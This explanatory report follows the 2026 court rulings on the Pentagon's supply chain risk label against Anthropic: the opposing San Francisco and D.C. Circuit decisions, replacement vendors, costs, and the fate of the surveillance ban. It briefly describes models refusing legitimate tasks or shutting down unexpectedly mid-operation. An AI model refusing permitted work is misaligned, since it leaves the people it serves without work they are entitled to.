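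The US District Court for the Northern District of California also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice before the penalties, and that notice would have made a difference. The company could have explained that it had no way to access a model once it was installed. Michael's memo had treated such access as the main danger.

None of this protected the restrictions themselves. Lin said several times that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked, and she did not require it to keep using Claude. If Hegseth had let the contract run out and bought from a competitor without comment, Anthropic would have had little to sue over. Her ruling limits what a government can do, beyond ending the relationship, to a vendor that refuses its demands.

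### The Washington ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the department had "ample support" for its view that using Claude posed a risk under the 2018 act. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority drew on two facts: restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

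The majority took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had dismissed a different worry, that Anthropic could switch Claude off or tamper with it, whereas the majority worried that the model might refuse tasks without anyone intervening.

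Models do sometimes refuse legitimate work, as the CDC found, but that worry is not very relevant to the dispute. An all-lawful-uses clause would not have removed the refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude, and other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. In San Francisco, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On speech, the majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Katsas wrote that it was for the president and the secretary of war to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

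Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had criticised Hegseth's decision, while her two colleagues asked whether a court could second-guess it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic did meet the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

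### How both rulings can stand

The two decisions do not legally conflict. They concern different orders under different statutes, and a judge in San Francisco does not have to follow an appeals court in Washington. The 2018 act is also broader because it does not require an adversary, so a well-meaning supplier could count as a risk if its product might fail when the military needs it.

The courts also considered different measures. Lin considered a ban covering agencies with no military role and a boycott order that the government would not defend. Those are much easier to see as punishment than one department's decision to keep one product out of its own systems.

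But the rulings conflict on the facts. Lin decided that officials were punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while Katsas and Rao decided that they were reacting to its contract terms. The evidence fits Lin's account better. The department had known about the restrictions for two years, and a day after designating Anthropic, it told the company that a new contract was close. It is unlikely to have done that if it thought Anthropic might endanger its troops. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, because a product can be both risky and hard to replace.

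On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice the 2018 act requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

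Lin's ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. It had already appealed her March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

### The replacements, and Mythos

The department quickly found other suppliers. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. Google followed in April, and the department announced its agreements with seven companies in May. In roughly two months, the department went from relying on one model for classified work to having a choice of several.

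The change was still difficult. Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude, and Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that time. Officials would not have needed the six months or the threat if they could have switched immediately.

The government also continued to seek Anthropic's newer technology. On 7 April, the day before the appeals court left the label in place, Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model to defend computer systems against attack. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports from about the same time, cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

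The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the department's lawyers were arguing that the company could not be trusted. Lin noted that the government did not explain why it wanted to work with a supplier it considered an intolerable risk.

Mythos gave Anthropic some bargaining power because it could find weaknesses in software, a capability officials urgently wanted. But that did little to protect the restrictions. Finding software weaknesses is very different from profiling Americans, so the government could use Mythos for that work without conceding anything on surveillance. Such an advantage also lasts only until a competitor catches up.

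### What refusing cost

Anthropic's July 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Anthropic had accepted the risk of losing it when it offered to help the department switch. Anthropic estimated that if all the other penalties took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the contract's maximum value.

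Other customers became nervous too. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work was not military.

These figures are Anthropic's own, and it had a strong incentive to make them large. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended most of the penalties by then. According to Reuters, Anthropic was still saying in September that the designation had cost it billions.

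Deterrence therefore worked against the vendor. The client could make far greater threats than the vendor could, and could make them before anyone had broken a rule. Anthropic was able to refuse because most of its business did not depend on the department, and because a judge suspended the worst penalties within a month. A small company that sells mainly to federal agencies would probably have signed.

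Anthropic also had unusually broad support in court. Retired military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it in Washington. The department's only outside supporter there was Thayer. None of Anthropic's main competitors filed there in its own name, though trade associations did.

### Will other vendors set limits?

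The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, without findings or a hearing. In a separate brief, 38 people working in AI said the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. CCIA, a technology industry group, had backed Anthropic in the case. After the Washington ruling, its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the decision widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position.

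It is hard to tell how many vendors have changed their behaviour because of this. All seven companies in the May announcement accepted "any lawful use", but Hegseth had ordered that wording in January, and he told Amodei in February that the other vendors had no objections. Some would probably have accepted it anyway. If a company considers a restriction but decides not to ask for it, nobody outside the company will know.

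OpenAI got extra wording on surveillance in March, which suggests that vendors can still negotiate some terms. Unlike Anthropic, though, OpenAI had already accepted all lawful uses and tied its limits to existing law. The department seems willing to discuss a promise to follow the law, but not a ban that goes beyond the law and is left to the vendor to interpret.

The Washington ruling could also discourage technical controls. The majority treated restrictions built into Claude as part of the evidence that it was a risk. By that reasoning, a filter that reliably blocked domestic profiling would count against the vendor, since it might also block something the military needed. If the full court leaves the ruling alone, vendors will have a reason to prefer contract clauses with no technical backing, which are safer for them but much easier for the client to ignore.

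The San Francisco ruling has the opposite effect, though a limited one. Under it, the government may not try to ruin a vendor for arguing in public. But Lin relied heavily on social media posts and on a memo that complained about press coverage. If officials said less next time, a vendor would have much less evidence to show a judge.

### Whether the ban on surveillance held

The ban survived in the sense that Anthropic never deleted it. It survived in practice only if the department obeyed it, or if someone stopped the department when it did not, and there is almost no evidence about either. No court or other public body has found that anyone used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Neither ruling addressed the question, because the lawsuits were about the penalties, not the department's use of Claude.

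The department's officials say they do not want to conduct such surveillance. Their demand that every vendor accept the same clause does not prove otherwise, because an agency can object to a rule on principle without planning to break it. The lack of a finding is also weak evidence of what happened, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and nobody has published an audit of them.

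The 180-day period for removing Claude ended in early September. Once the department stops using the model, it can no longer break Anthropic's terms, and Americans' protection depends on the looser contracts of the companies that replaced Anthropic.
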